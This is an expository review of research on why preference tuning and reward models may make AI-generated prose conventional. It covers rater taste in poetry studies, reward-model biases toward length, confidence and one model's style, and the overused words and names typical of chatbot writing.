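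What readers think they are reading can change how they read. Miall and Kuiken cite an experiment in which Zwaan presented the same texts as either newspaper articles or literature. People who thought they were reading literature read more slowly and remembered more of the exact wording. Hoffstaedter found that people judged 10 of 24 texts more poetic when she introduced them as poems, but the effect appeared only in texts with few poetic features. A rater who finds a short story between a cover letter and a recipe might read it as another chatbot answer and pay less attention to its wording than a magazine reader would.

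### The AI poetry study

The best-known evidence that people prefer easy poems comes from a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and the first five short poems that ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote in each poet's style. In one experiment, people read five real poems and five imitations, and did slightly worse than chance at telling which was which. In the other, people rated ten poems for 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, originality and wit, and tended to rate the imitations higher.

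Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, quotes Porter and Machery's explanation that the imitations were easier to understand. Most participants rarely read poetry. A plain poem could give them an image or a mood at once, while the real poems would have rewarded a closer reading that they had no time or wish to do. In Graf and Landwehr's terms, the participants judged by pleasure where a more committed reader might have found interest.

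The study gives this explanation some support. Participants used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the real poems. But these comments come from the authorship experiment, in which people explained why they thought a person or a machine had written a poem, not why they liked it. Someone looking for signs of a machine has an extra reason to mention confusion. Also, four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which a modern reader might not understand even when the thought is simple.

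The two sets of poems also differed in more than ease of meaning. Davis analyzed 49 of the imitations, leaving out one in which ChatGPT had copied the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. All but two regularly alternated stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. All but six used one of the two most common rhyme schemes. The vocabulary was mostly easier than in the real poems, and the imitations contained no literary or historical allusions.

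People who seldom read poetry may have rated the imitations higher because they expect a poem to rhyme and scan. This would still be a preference for the familiar, since rhyme makes the sound of a line easier to predict. But the preference would be for familiar form, so the remedy would be different. A developer could satisfy it with a poem in rhyming quatrains that is otherwise strange and difficult.

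The choice of poems also matters, because the ratings covered only five human poems and one or two very difficult ones could have lowered the average noticeably. Davis describes the real poems in the collection as "rather difficult and spiky", and suspects that poems by Longfellow, A. E. Housman, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better. If they did, the original result would reflect the poems' difficulty more than their human authorship. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people how well they understood each poem. If the preference came from ease, it should shrink when they compare poems that people found equally clear.

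The study also bears on the view that raters choose conventional text because it is better. Davis thinks it is close to objectively true that a real Whitman poem in the collection is far better than its imitation. If he is right, readers may in this case prefer the more conventional text even though it is worse. But he accepts that preferring the cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable.

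The participants who judged authorship had little chance to notice how alike the imitations were, because they saw only ten poems and nobody had told them what ChatGPT's poems usually look like. Davis found that a simple rule based on stanza and rhyme would identify the author correctly for about 88% of the poems, far more than the participants did.

### Experienced and inexperienced readers

In Porter and Machery's study, 90.4% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and 66.8% were not familiar at all with the poet whose work they had to judge. Participants who reported more experience with poetry were no better at identifying the imitations. But that result is about recognition, and an experienced reader can mistake an imitation for the poet's own work and still have different taste from a novice.

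Comments from critics offer only anecdotal evidence that taste differs. Davis, a computer scientist, found none of the imitations original or interesting, with one arguable exception. In University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a poetry professor suggests that the participants' preference may simply be a matter of taste. Both knew which poems ChatGPT had written, so their opinions are not comparable with those of people who rated poems without knowing the author.

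Even readers with some experience of literature may not prefer what critics admire. Davis recalls that the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without naming the poets, an experiment Richards described in 1929. According to George Orwell's account, the students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and a sentimental ballad, and were cool toward a sonnet by Donne. One wrote that a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins was the worst they had ever read. Readers' preference for easy verse over difficult verse therefore predates chatbots by decades.

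Inexperienced readers seem to notice unusual language too. Miall and Kuiken found that the response to foregrounding did not depend on literary experience. In an earlier study by Van Peer, readers with different amounts of training largely agreed on which lines of six poems were striking. The difference between experienced and inexperienced readers may therefore come later, when they try to interpret a line they have noticed. Silvia's study of polygons suggests the same thing, since people's confidence in understanding art affected what they found interesting but not what they found pleasing.

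If so, replacing ordinary raters with experts might change the preference data less than developers hope, unless the developers also change the question. An expert asked to say quickly which of two poems is more enjoyable may choose much as a novice would. Researchers could check this by having both groups compare the same unlabeled stories, once for enjoyment and once for interest. The theory predicts that the groups will differ more on interest.

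### What an author's name does

Readers' opinions of machine writing also depend on whether they know a machine wrote it. The technology news site eWeek reports that participants in the poetry study thought less of a poem if they had been told it was AI-generated. Any study that tells readers who wrote a text measures this reaction together with their reaction to the text itself.

Haverals and Martin (2026) separated the two in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the styles, including sonnet, dream and Cockney, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each. Then 556 people each read five pairs and said which passage better matched the named style. Some saw no author's name, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names reversed. Thirteen language models did the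 same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

| Author labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Averaging the last two rows roughly cancels the effect of the labels. For people the average is 54.7%, close to the result without labels, so the text alone gave GPT-4 an advantage of about 5 percentage points over an even split. The labels moved people's choices by about 7 points in either direction, so an author's name mattered slightly more to them than the difference between GPT-4's writing and Queneau's. The labels moved the language models' choices by 17 points in either direction. The models reacted in much the same way when Haverals and Martin replaced the names with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

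People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they were unlabelled, but this is weak evidence that they like easy prose. They were judging which passage fitted a style, and the most typical sonnet or the thickest Cockney may fit best even if readers would enjoy a subtler version more. Queneau was also playing with the styles, while GPT-4 was directly instructed to produce each one.

Author labels may change how easy a text is to read. Haverals and Martin cite an experiment in which people processed the same metaphors faster and found them more meaningful when they believed the metaphors were by a famous poet rather than a computer program. Someone who trusts the author may expect a strange phrase to make sense and look for its meaning. A base model gives the words the same log-likelihood under either label, so a study that uses typicality to measure ease would miss this difference.

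Authorship labels probably have little direct effect on preference tuning, because a prejudice against machine writing affects both answers equally when both come from models. The labels could still matter indirectly if raters who know that a chatbot wrote both poems don't try to find a meaning in the stranger one. That poem would then lose more often than if they thought a poet had written it.

### Where the preference is likely to appear

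The poetry study suggests a preference for easy poems, but its participants rarely read poetry, were comparing short poems by difficult poets, and had no author's reputation to encourage a second reading. The experiments with phrases and stories show that ordinary readers also respond to novelty if they can make sense of it. So the preference for ease appears to depend on whether readers are able and willing to make the effort a text requires.

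Rating chatbot answers resembles the poetry study in that many raters are not specialists in what they judge and have little reason to reread a difficult story. But two stories from the same tuned model are usually both coherent and easy to read, so they differ far less than a real T. S. Eliot poem does from an imitation by ChatGPT-3.5. Any preference for ease should therefore have a smaller effect on each choice, and whether that smaller effect matters depends on how much training amplifies it.

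The conditions under which people rate stories may also be easier to change than their taste. Researchers could give people matched stories with conventional and unusual endings. Some would choose between them immediately, and others would choose a day later, after rereading both and explaining each ending in a sentence. If the second group chose the unusual story more often, developers could collect more varied preferences from the same raters by giving them more time. If both groups favored the conventional ending equally, haste would not be the reason, and a preference for the familiar would be a more plausible explanation.

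## Do reward models learn to prefer predictable text?

Raters' taste for typical text can change a model's writing only if training passes it on to the model. In the usual method, the reward model must learn to score typical text higher than equally good but less typical text. Researchers can test this without raters by having trained reward models score texts.

The three explanations predict different results. If familiarity bias causes the sameness, reward models should score typical text higher even when quality is equal. If raters choose predictable prose because it is better, that difference in scores should disappear when quality is equal. If the training data and objectives cause the sameness, reward models need not score typical text higher.

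Much of the recent evidence concerns language models used as judges. A judge's preference for predictable text could come from any stage of its training, including the original training on text prediction, so it isn't necessarily learned from raters.

### Three preferences that are easy to confuse

A reward model might score a text highly because the text is typical, meaning predictable to any language model. It might also be responding to one particular model's style, or to length and polish.

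Typical wording, a particular model's style and length often occur together. A long, confident answer in the style of a popular chatbot will usually also have a high average log-likelihood, so a simple correlation between reward and likelihood can't show which feature raised the reward. Each preference would affect training differently. Rewarding typical wording would make prose more conventional, while rewarding one model's style would make other models copy its habits, even eccentric ones. Rewarding length would make stories longer without necessarily making them alike.

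### The style of one model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated the style of one model from general predictability. They started with the log-likelihood of an answer under one model, then subtracted its typical log-likelihood under a panel of others:

s(model) = log P(answer | prompt) / number of bytes in the answer

Δ(model) = s(model) − median of s over the other models

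They divided by bytes instead of tokens because different models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a plain answer scores −0.30 under Qwen2.5-7B and has a median of −0.40 under the other models, while an odd answer scores −0.80 under Qwen2.5-7B and has a median of −0.90 under the others. The plain answer is much more predictable, but Δ is 0.10 for both because Qwen2.5-7B predicts each one better than the other models do by the same amount. If rewards rise with Δ, the reward model favors something specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

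The researchers used five reward models to score 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to users' requests. Four of the reward models are recent, and the fifth is an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. The panel had ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and the table shows rank correlations between reward and Δ for four of them.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
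|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

Most of the correlations were weak. The average size across all ten panel models was about 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. The largest, 0.37, corresponds to 14%. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B. If developers train on rewards like these, models from different companies could drift toward the same style, even if no rater saw their output.

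The reward models weren't simply favoring the style of the models they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B is based on Qwen3-8B, but its rewards had a correlation of only 0.06 with that model's style. Fein and colleagues think reward models may learn the styles of the models that wrote their training data, since Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are common in public preference datasets.

The measure doesn't control for answer quality. If Qwen2.5-7B predicts good answers better than most of the panel does, good answers will have a higher Δ, and a sound reward model will appear to favor Qwen2.5-7B's style. But quality probably isn't the whole explanation, because the newer Qwen3-8B should predict good answers at least as well, and its correlations were only 0.06 to 0.15.

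The subtraction also removes general predictability, which is what the explanation from taste concerns. The study therefore shows that reward models can learn to prefer a style, but not that they learn to prefer typical text. Comparing the rewards with the panel's median likelihood in the same data could help show whether they do.

### Length and confidence

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length using grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the shorter ones 171. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

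| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old reward model didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and gave long answers higher scores. The four newer ones penalized wordiness, sometimes so heavily that they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

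In general chat, longer answers still tended to earn higher rewards, with a correlation between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer reward models across a broad set of prompts. But this figure mixes different requests, some of which call for long answers. In another test, the correlation among answers to the same prompt was between −0.06 and 0.13. A study that compares likelihood with reward across different prompts could therefore find a strong effect of length even if raters comparing two answers to one prompt would show hardly any.

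Confident wording had a large effect on which answers the reward models preferred. When the researchers changed "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in correct answers, those answers beat a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average across the five reward models. Confident wording can therefore outweigh correctness, and a reward model with this preference would push a model trained on it toward assured, uniform prose. This isn't evidence of typicality bias, though, because raters may dislike hedging for reasons unrelated to how predictable it is.

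### Following two families through training

If preference tuning teaches models to prefer predictable text, that preference should appear or grow during training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both families have a base model, a version after SFT and a version after DPO. OLMo-2 also has a final version trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

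Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers measured the stories' surprisal in two ways. The first was the average surprisal per token under the other family's base model, which shows how predictable the stories are to a model from a different family. The second was the surprisal under the family's own final model minus the surprisal under its own base model, which is negative when training has made the family's model better at predicting the story.

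| Writer | Surprisal to an outsider | Own final model minus own base model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

The stories became more predictable to an outsider during SFT, and DPO reversed this very slightly. But the second measure kept falling during DPO. Preference tuning seems to have moved the writing toward each family's own style without making it more predictable in general. If DPO mainly amplified a preference for typical text, one would expect the writing to become more predictable in general too.

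The second measure exaggerates the difference between the first and last versions, because a model easily predicts its own output. Neither of the models used for scoring wrote the OLMo-2 SFT or DPO stories, so that comparison avoids this problem, and the measure still fell from −0.121 for the SFT stories to −0.567 for the DPO stories. Part of the fall reflects a style that chatbots share. When Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted the corresponding figure for the other family's models, about two-thirds of the OLMo-2 change and a little under half of the Zephyr change remained.

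### The same models as judges

Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers gave it both stories and the start of a sentence saying which response was better, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the next word. They estimated how the choice depended on the difference in surprisal between the stories, controlling for order and length.

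The first column of figures in the table shows how much one additional nat of surprisal per token changed the probability that the judge chose a story as better. A nat is the unit of surprisal measured with natural logarithms. A negative figure means the judge favored predictable stories. The other columns show how often the judge chose a story over the same words in random order.

| Judge | Effect of surprisal | Story over scrambled words, "better" | Story over scrambled words, "more creative" |
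|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

In the average pair given to the OLMo-2 judges, the two stories differed in predictability by 0.40 nats per token. For such a pair, the base model favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points and the final model by about 2.8, an increase of half a point. In Zephyr, the estimates moved in the opposite direction.

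These estimates are uncertain. With 95% confidence, the growth was at most 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. For scale, the typicality bias estimated from HelpSteer, a weight of 0.57 on log-likelihood per token, would favor the more predictable story in an average pair by about 6 points. By this comparison, preference tuning gave these judges less than half of the bias found in the HelpSteer ratings, and perhaps none. The comparison is rough because HelpSteer contains general questions, the two studies used different base models to measure surprisal, and a judge's probabilities needn't match the rate at which people choose.

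Training changed the judges' response to length much more than their response to predictability. Doubling a story's length lowered its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points in the OLMo-2 base model and about 11 in the final model. For Zephyr, it raised the chance by about 5 points in the base model and 12 after DPO. Since the experiment detected these changes, it would probably also have detected a strong preference for predictable stories if training had produced one.

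When asked which text was more creative, Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled words over the story 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it interpreted "creative" as "unusual". Given the same question, the three OLMo-2 versions trained beyond the base model mostly answered "A", whichever position the story was in. Repeating the test on the two SFT judges with each model's chat template made little difference, but changing "creative" to "better" restored good performance. A developer who asks a small model to reward creativity might therefore end up rewarding nonsense.

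Even with "better", none of the judges could reliably tell when a story answered the wrong prompt. They preferred the story that fitted the prompt in only 50% to 70% of cases. Their choices are evidence of how they respond to a story's text, but weak evidence of whether they would notice that a predictable story had ignored the user's request.

The study also used only ten prompts, so its calculation of the upper bound may be too optimistic. Models of 7 billion parameters may judge differently from much larger ones. Some stories stopped mid-sentence because of a length limit. The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training. When the researchers controlled for stage in the longer stories, the OLMo-2 preference for predictable stories largely disappeared or reversed, so they make no claim about whether the judges prefer predictable or unpredictable stories.

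The judges also aren't reward models, but a model trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, which may include preferences that don't appear when someone asks the model for a verdict. Researchers could use the SFT and DPO versions of a model to calculate this reward for the same stories, then check whether it rises with typicality under an unrelated base model. This would test what the model learned from the training comparisons without depending on how it interprets the word "better".

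### Judges and machine-written stories

Other studies have found that fully trained models used as judges favor predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini describe 2024 work by Wataoka and others, in which judges gave text with low perplexity higher scores than people did. The judges seemed to prefer their own writing because they favored any text that was easy for them to predict.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared how people and a single open model judged stories. The sample was 100 human stories from Reddit and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people and the judge model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them.

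People rated the human and model stories about equally, though the models' stories scored slightly higher on authenticity and elaboration. The judge scored the models' stories higher on all 11 qualities. On six of them, including originality and creativity, it gave all the models' stories a perfect 5. The human stories averaged 4.68 for originality and 4.90 for creativity, so the difference in creativity was small.

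The judge also gave lower scores on every quality to stories it found less predictable, and the relationship was stronger for originality and novelty than for surprise. Rating more predictable stories as more original seems odd, but the models' stories are probably both more predictable to the judge and better edited than random Reddit posts. If the correlation was calculated across both groups, the judge could have produced it by preferring clean prose, without preferring predictable text.

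People also tended to give higher ratings to stories with lower perplexity, but only weakly. The strongest correlation between perplexity and their scores was −0.23, for how effective a story was. People may therefore share part of the judge's preference.

These results are compatible with the OLMo-2 and Zephyr study, which measured how much a preference grew during training. A fully trained judge could favor predictable text because it was first trained to predict text. The OLMo-2 base model already favored predictable text before preference tuning. This bias could still make the writing of models trained on the judge's ratings more uniform, but it wouldn't have come from human raters.

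### When the better text is more original

Another way to test whether reward models prefer conventional writing is to give them pairs of texts in which people chose the more creative one. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench for this purpose in *Beyond Correctness*. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed those with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and 2 meant competent but predictable. The benchmark includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least one point and for which two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

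Four standard reward models, which read a text and output a number, chose the higher-rated text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen language models used as judges averaged 53.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding, reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and that judging creative quality may require explicit reasoning.

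The 81.8% is the best result of one model in one language. The three reasoning reward models averaged about 65% across both languages, and one of them scored 50.3% in Chinese. The four models behind the 52.7% also differed. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance would produce. Another was designed to score mathematics, so its failure with poems is not surprising.

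Some of the other figures may be unreliable. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The English results for two different reward models are identical in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The percentages for Chinese poetry seem to be based on 11 choices, so a reported swing from 18.2% to 81.8% may be the difference between 2 and 9 correct choices.

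### What chance accuracy means

A reward model that scores 50% on such pairs may be unable to judge creative writing, or it may favor conventional text while something else cancels out the effect. If the winning text were always the more original one, a model that always favored the more conventional text would score zero. The actual results are far above that, which rules out an overwhelming preference for conventional text.

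These results don't rule out a mild bias toward typical text. The estimates from HelpSteer imply that raters choose the more typical of two equally correct answers about 57% of the time. A reward model with that bias and no other preference would score 43% if the winner were always the less typical text. If it also favored good writing to some degree, it could easily reach 52.7%.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring how typical each text is and separating the pairs where the winner is more typical from those where it is less typical. Suppose the two groups are the same size. A reward model with no preference for typical text might choose the winner 52.5% of the time in both groups. One that prefers typical text might choose the winner 65% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. Both have an overall accuracy of 52.5%, but only the second reward model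 would push a language model toward conventional prose.

A reward model that is no better than chance at picking the better story could still reduce variety, because training with a weak KL penalty amplifies its random errors. But such errors should favor unusual stories as often as conventional ones, so they don't explain why many models repeat the same ideas.

### Reward models trained on stories

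Standard reward models can learn what some readers want from fiction. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired human stories written for the same Reddit prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner. They used only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that it hadn't simply had more time to collect votes. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones.

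The best of these reward models, which used the ordinary Bradley-Terry method described earlier, agreed with the votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained judges and now an old model, agreed 73% of the time. Having a reward model write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what *Beyond Correctness* suggests. The low scores on WritingPreferenceBench may therefore be due more to the reward models' training data than to their design.

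The researchers also had to correct for length, because the longer story won 65% of the pairs before they balanced the data. A reward model trained on the unbalanced data strongly preferred longer stories and scored only about 70% on the balanced test.

When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that the stories voters preferred often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, while the losing ones often felt dry or confusing. This was an informal reading of a small sample, but it doesn't suggest that voters want the most conventional story. People who visit a writing forum have probably read many stories for similar prompts, so they may be more tired of familiar plots than paid raters would be. A reward model trained on their votes could learn to give surprising stories higher scores.

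That taste transferred only partly to other people and to machine-written stories. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. One might have expected a much clearer preference between the two extremes out of 64. The stories may have been too alike for the choice to matter much, or the crowdworkers' taste may have differed from that of Reddit voters.

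### What written criteria leave out

Developers increasingly replace raters' choices with written criteria that a language model applies. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's preferences such criteria miss. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields. The judgements come from real decisions rather than paid ratings. For fiction, these include upvotes, magazine selections, awards and book deals.

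The researchers had language models propose criteria that might predict the judgements, such as conciseness. They turned these into programs and written instructions for a judge, and trained a model to predict people's preferences from the results. They compared this model with one that could also learn directly from the texts. They also estimated how many criteria remained undiscovered, based on how often the last round of proposals produced a new one.

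The model that learned from the texts predicted preferences better in every field, with some of the largest gaps in creative writing. People who examined the results found that the criteria missed the most when a text was novel, clearly written or surprising. Spangher and colleagues also report that the more a preference model emphasizes written criteria, the more it loses of what those criteria don't capture.

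If so, replacing raters with written criteria could make models' prose more conventional even if the raters had no typicality bias, because their choices may reflect a liking for surprise that is hard to put into words. However, the study doesn't measure typicality, and the researchers don't claim that the gap is entirely a matter of taste. The dataset has both popular votes and expert selections for fiction, so a more direct test would be to train a reward model on each and compare how strongly the two models favor typical stories.

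### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

If a reward model favors typical text, a developer might try to remove that preference directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues did this for length. They found the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise answers, which gives a direction, and removed the part of each answer's activity that lay along it. Afterward, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the wordy correct answer over a wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and did no worse with concise answers.

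The method also worked for hedging, but failed for agreement with the user. On one set of questions, a user's wrong answer misled Skywork-Qwen-8B 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%, but a user's correct answer also fixed the reward model's mistakes only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. The style of a particular model was also hard to remove, because no single direction accounted for it. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too closely connected to content for a simple correction to work. Typicality may be equally hard to remove, since clear and correct answers also tend to be predictable.

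Fein and colleagues cite *Reward bias substitution* (Lamparth et al., May 2026) for the finding that correcting a single bias tends to redirect optimization toward other biases. They suggest this happens because unwanted features are correlated with quality and with one another.

It can happen even without such correlations. Suppose a reward is the weighted sum of quality, length and typicality, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and that the three are independent and normally distributed among the reference model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the exact solution for preference tuning, the average of each feature rises by its weight divided by β. The table compares training with and without the preference for length. In the last row, the developer removes that preference and lowers β until the tuned model is as far from the reference model as it was before the removal.

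| Reward | β | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Rise in typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| Length removed | 0.22 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Length removed, same distance | 0.18 | 2.79 | 0 | 1.11 |

If β stays the same, removing the preference for length does no harm. But if a developer trains until the model has moved a certain distance, its answers will move 25% further toward typical text than before. The answers will also be better, so the developer may be satisfied and not notice that the prose has become more conventional.

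Conversely, if a developer removes a preference for typical text, training might produce longer answers or a stronger imitation of one model's style. A test of the correction would therefore have to measure length and style as well as typicality, both in the reward model's scores and in the answers of the model trained on them.

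## Do raters' preferences explain the verbal tics?

Readers often recognize a chatbot by its verbal tics, the words, phrases and constructions it uses far more often than people do. Raters' taste does not easily explain these tics. If raters like what is familiar, training should make models overuse whatever is already common, but many tics are rare in human writing.

### How common the tics are

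Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, showed six models about 500 words from each of more than 8,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They asked the models for 500 more words in the same style and compared the results with what the person had written next. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compared several models' stories with human writing, including Reddit fiction and older books. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four recent models to write or tell a story, without giving a subject, and compared the vocabulary of the 20,000 stories they collected with that of 2,700 contemporary novels.

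| Habit | Model | Rate compared with human text |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("evading Show's heavy blows") | GPT-4o | 5.3 times |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development") | GPT-4o | 2.1 times |
| "It's not X, it's Y" | Some models | 6.3 times |
| "Tapestry" | GPT-4o | 155 times |
| "Lighthouse" | Four recent models | about 550 times |
| "Elias" | Four recent models | about 900 times |
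| A heart that hammered against ribs | Gemma 3 12B | 1,192 times |

A word that people hardly ever write can have a very large overuse ratio even if a model seldom uses it. Gemma used the name Elara 85,513 times as often as people do, mostly because the name is so rare in human writing. Readers are more likely to notice how many answers contain a tic. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, and "lighthouse" in 51% of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

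Some names are specific to one company's models. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer 100 times and used Marcus Chen every time. GPT models tend to produce Elara Voss, a name that apparently nobody used before chatbots and that now appears in more than 60 books on Amazon.

Models also change the grammar of other people's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with a model had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. Even when models made only minimal edits, adjectives rose by 40% to 87%. But such differences can be small. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), model text had more negations and adverbial clauses than human text, but the linguistic features together explained only 5.6% of the variation.

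### Tics that come and go

Many scientists now publish text that contains these words. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* and found that certain style words abruptly became more common after chatbots appeared. From this they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

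A verbal tic can fade quickly. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), "delve" appeared in 0.5% of articles in 2022, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. "Nuanced" was still rising, from 0.8% in 2022 to 8.2% in 2025. Of the 80 terms in the study, 30 became less common in 2025.

"Delve" also rose and fell in papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) offers two possible reasons for the fall: authors learned to avoid the word, or newer models stopped producing it. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives some evidence that the models changed. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, often produces the Korean words that faded in 2026, such as those for "emphasize" and "explore", while 2026 models produce the words that were still rising. But the comparison covers only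 five models, and words chosen because they peaked in 2024 would tend to fall back anyway.

A stable human taste doesn't easily explain this turnover. People's liking for familiar or polished language presumably didn't change much between 2024 and 2026, so tics that came directly from it should have lasted. However, developers may have suppressed the most notorious words, and raters may have tired of them.

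### Why typicality doesn't predict a tic

Typicality bias does predict some habits, such as using already common phrases even more often than people do. "One of the most" is among the most common four-word sequences in English, and in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) it appears 2,787 times in the model texts and 870 times in the human ones.

Typicality bias can make a leading word dominate, but it can't make a rare word like "tapestry" the most likely choice. Suppose a base model completes "The city's history is a rich" with "mix" 99.9% of the time and with "tapestry" 0.1% of the time. If the bias squares these probabilities, "tapestry" falls from one completion in a thousand to about one in a million. The base models in the study by Reinhart and colleagues didn't already favor such words. Given the same openings as the tuned models, the base versions of Llama 3 used grammar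 and vocabulary at close to human rates.

Yet model prose as a whole is very predictable. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) compared texts of the same length and found that 74% to 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 was more predictable to a language model than the median text by a professional writer. Predictable prose can contain rare tics because one word hardly changes the average predictability of a long answer. In a 200-token answer, the typicality bias estimated from HelpSteer would lead raters to choose "mix" over "tapestry" only 50.5% of the time. The bias therefore barely discourages a tic, and a slight liking for "tapestry" for other reasons would outweigh it.

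A phrase can also feel familiar even though it is rare in most text. Many readers will have come across a hammering heart in novels. Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of the overused words are ordinary in fiction and stand out because models use them in other genres. A preference for the familiar might explain why models overuse some of these words, even where log-likelihood does not. It explains the models' grammar less well, because participial clauses and abstract nouns pack more information into each sentence, which usually makes prose harder to read.

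### What else could produce a tic

Raters may treat certain words as signs of polish. Someone skimming an answer on an unfamiliar subject might see "intricate" or "underscore" and assume that the writer was careful. If so, people should prefer a text with such words to an otherwise identical one without them. The tics should also sound learned or literary, which fits "tapestry" better than the name "Elias".

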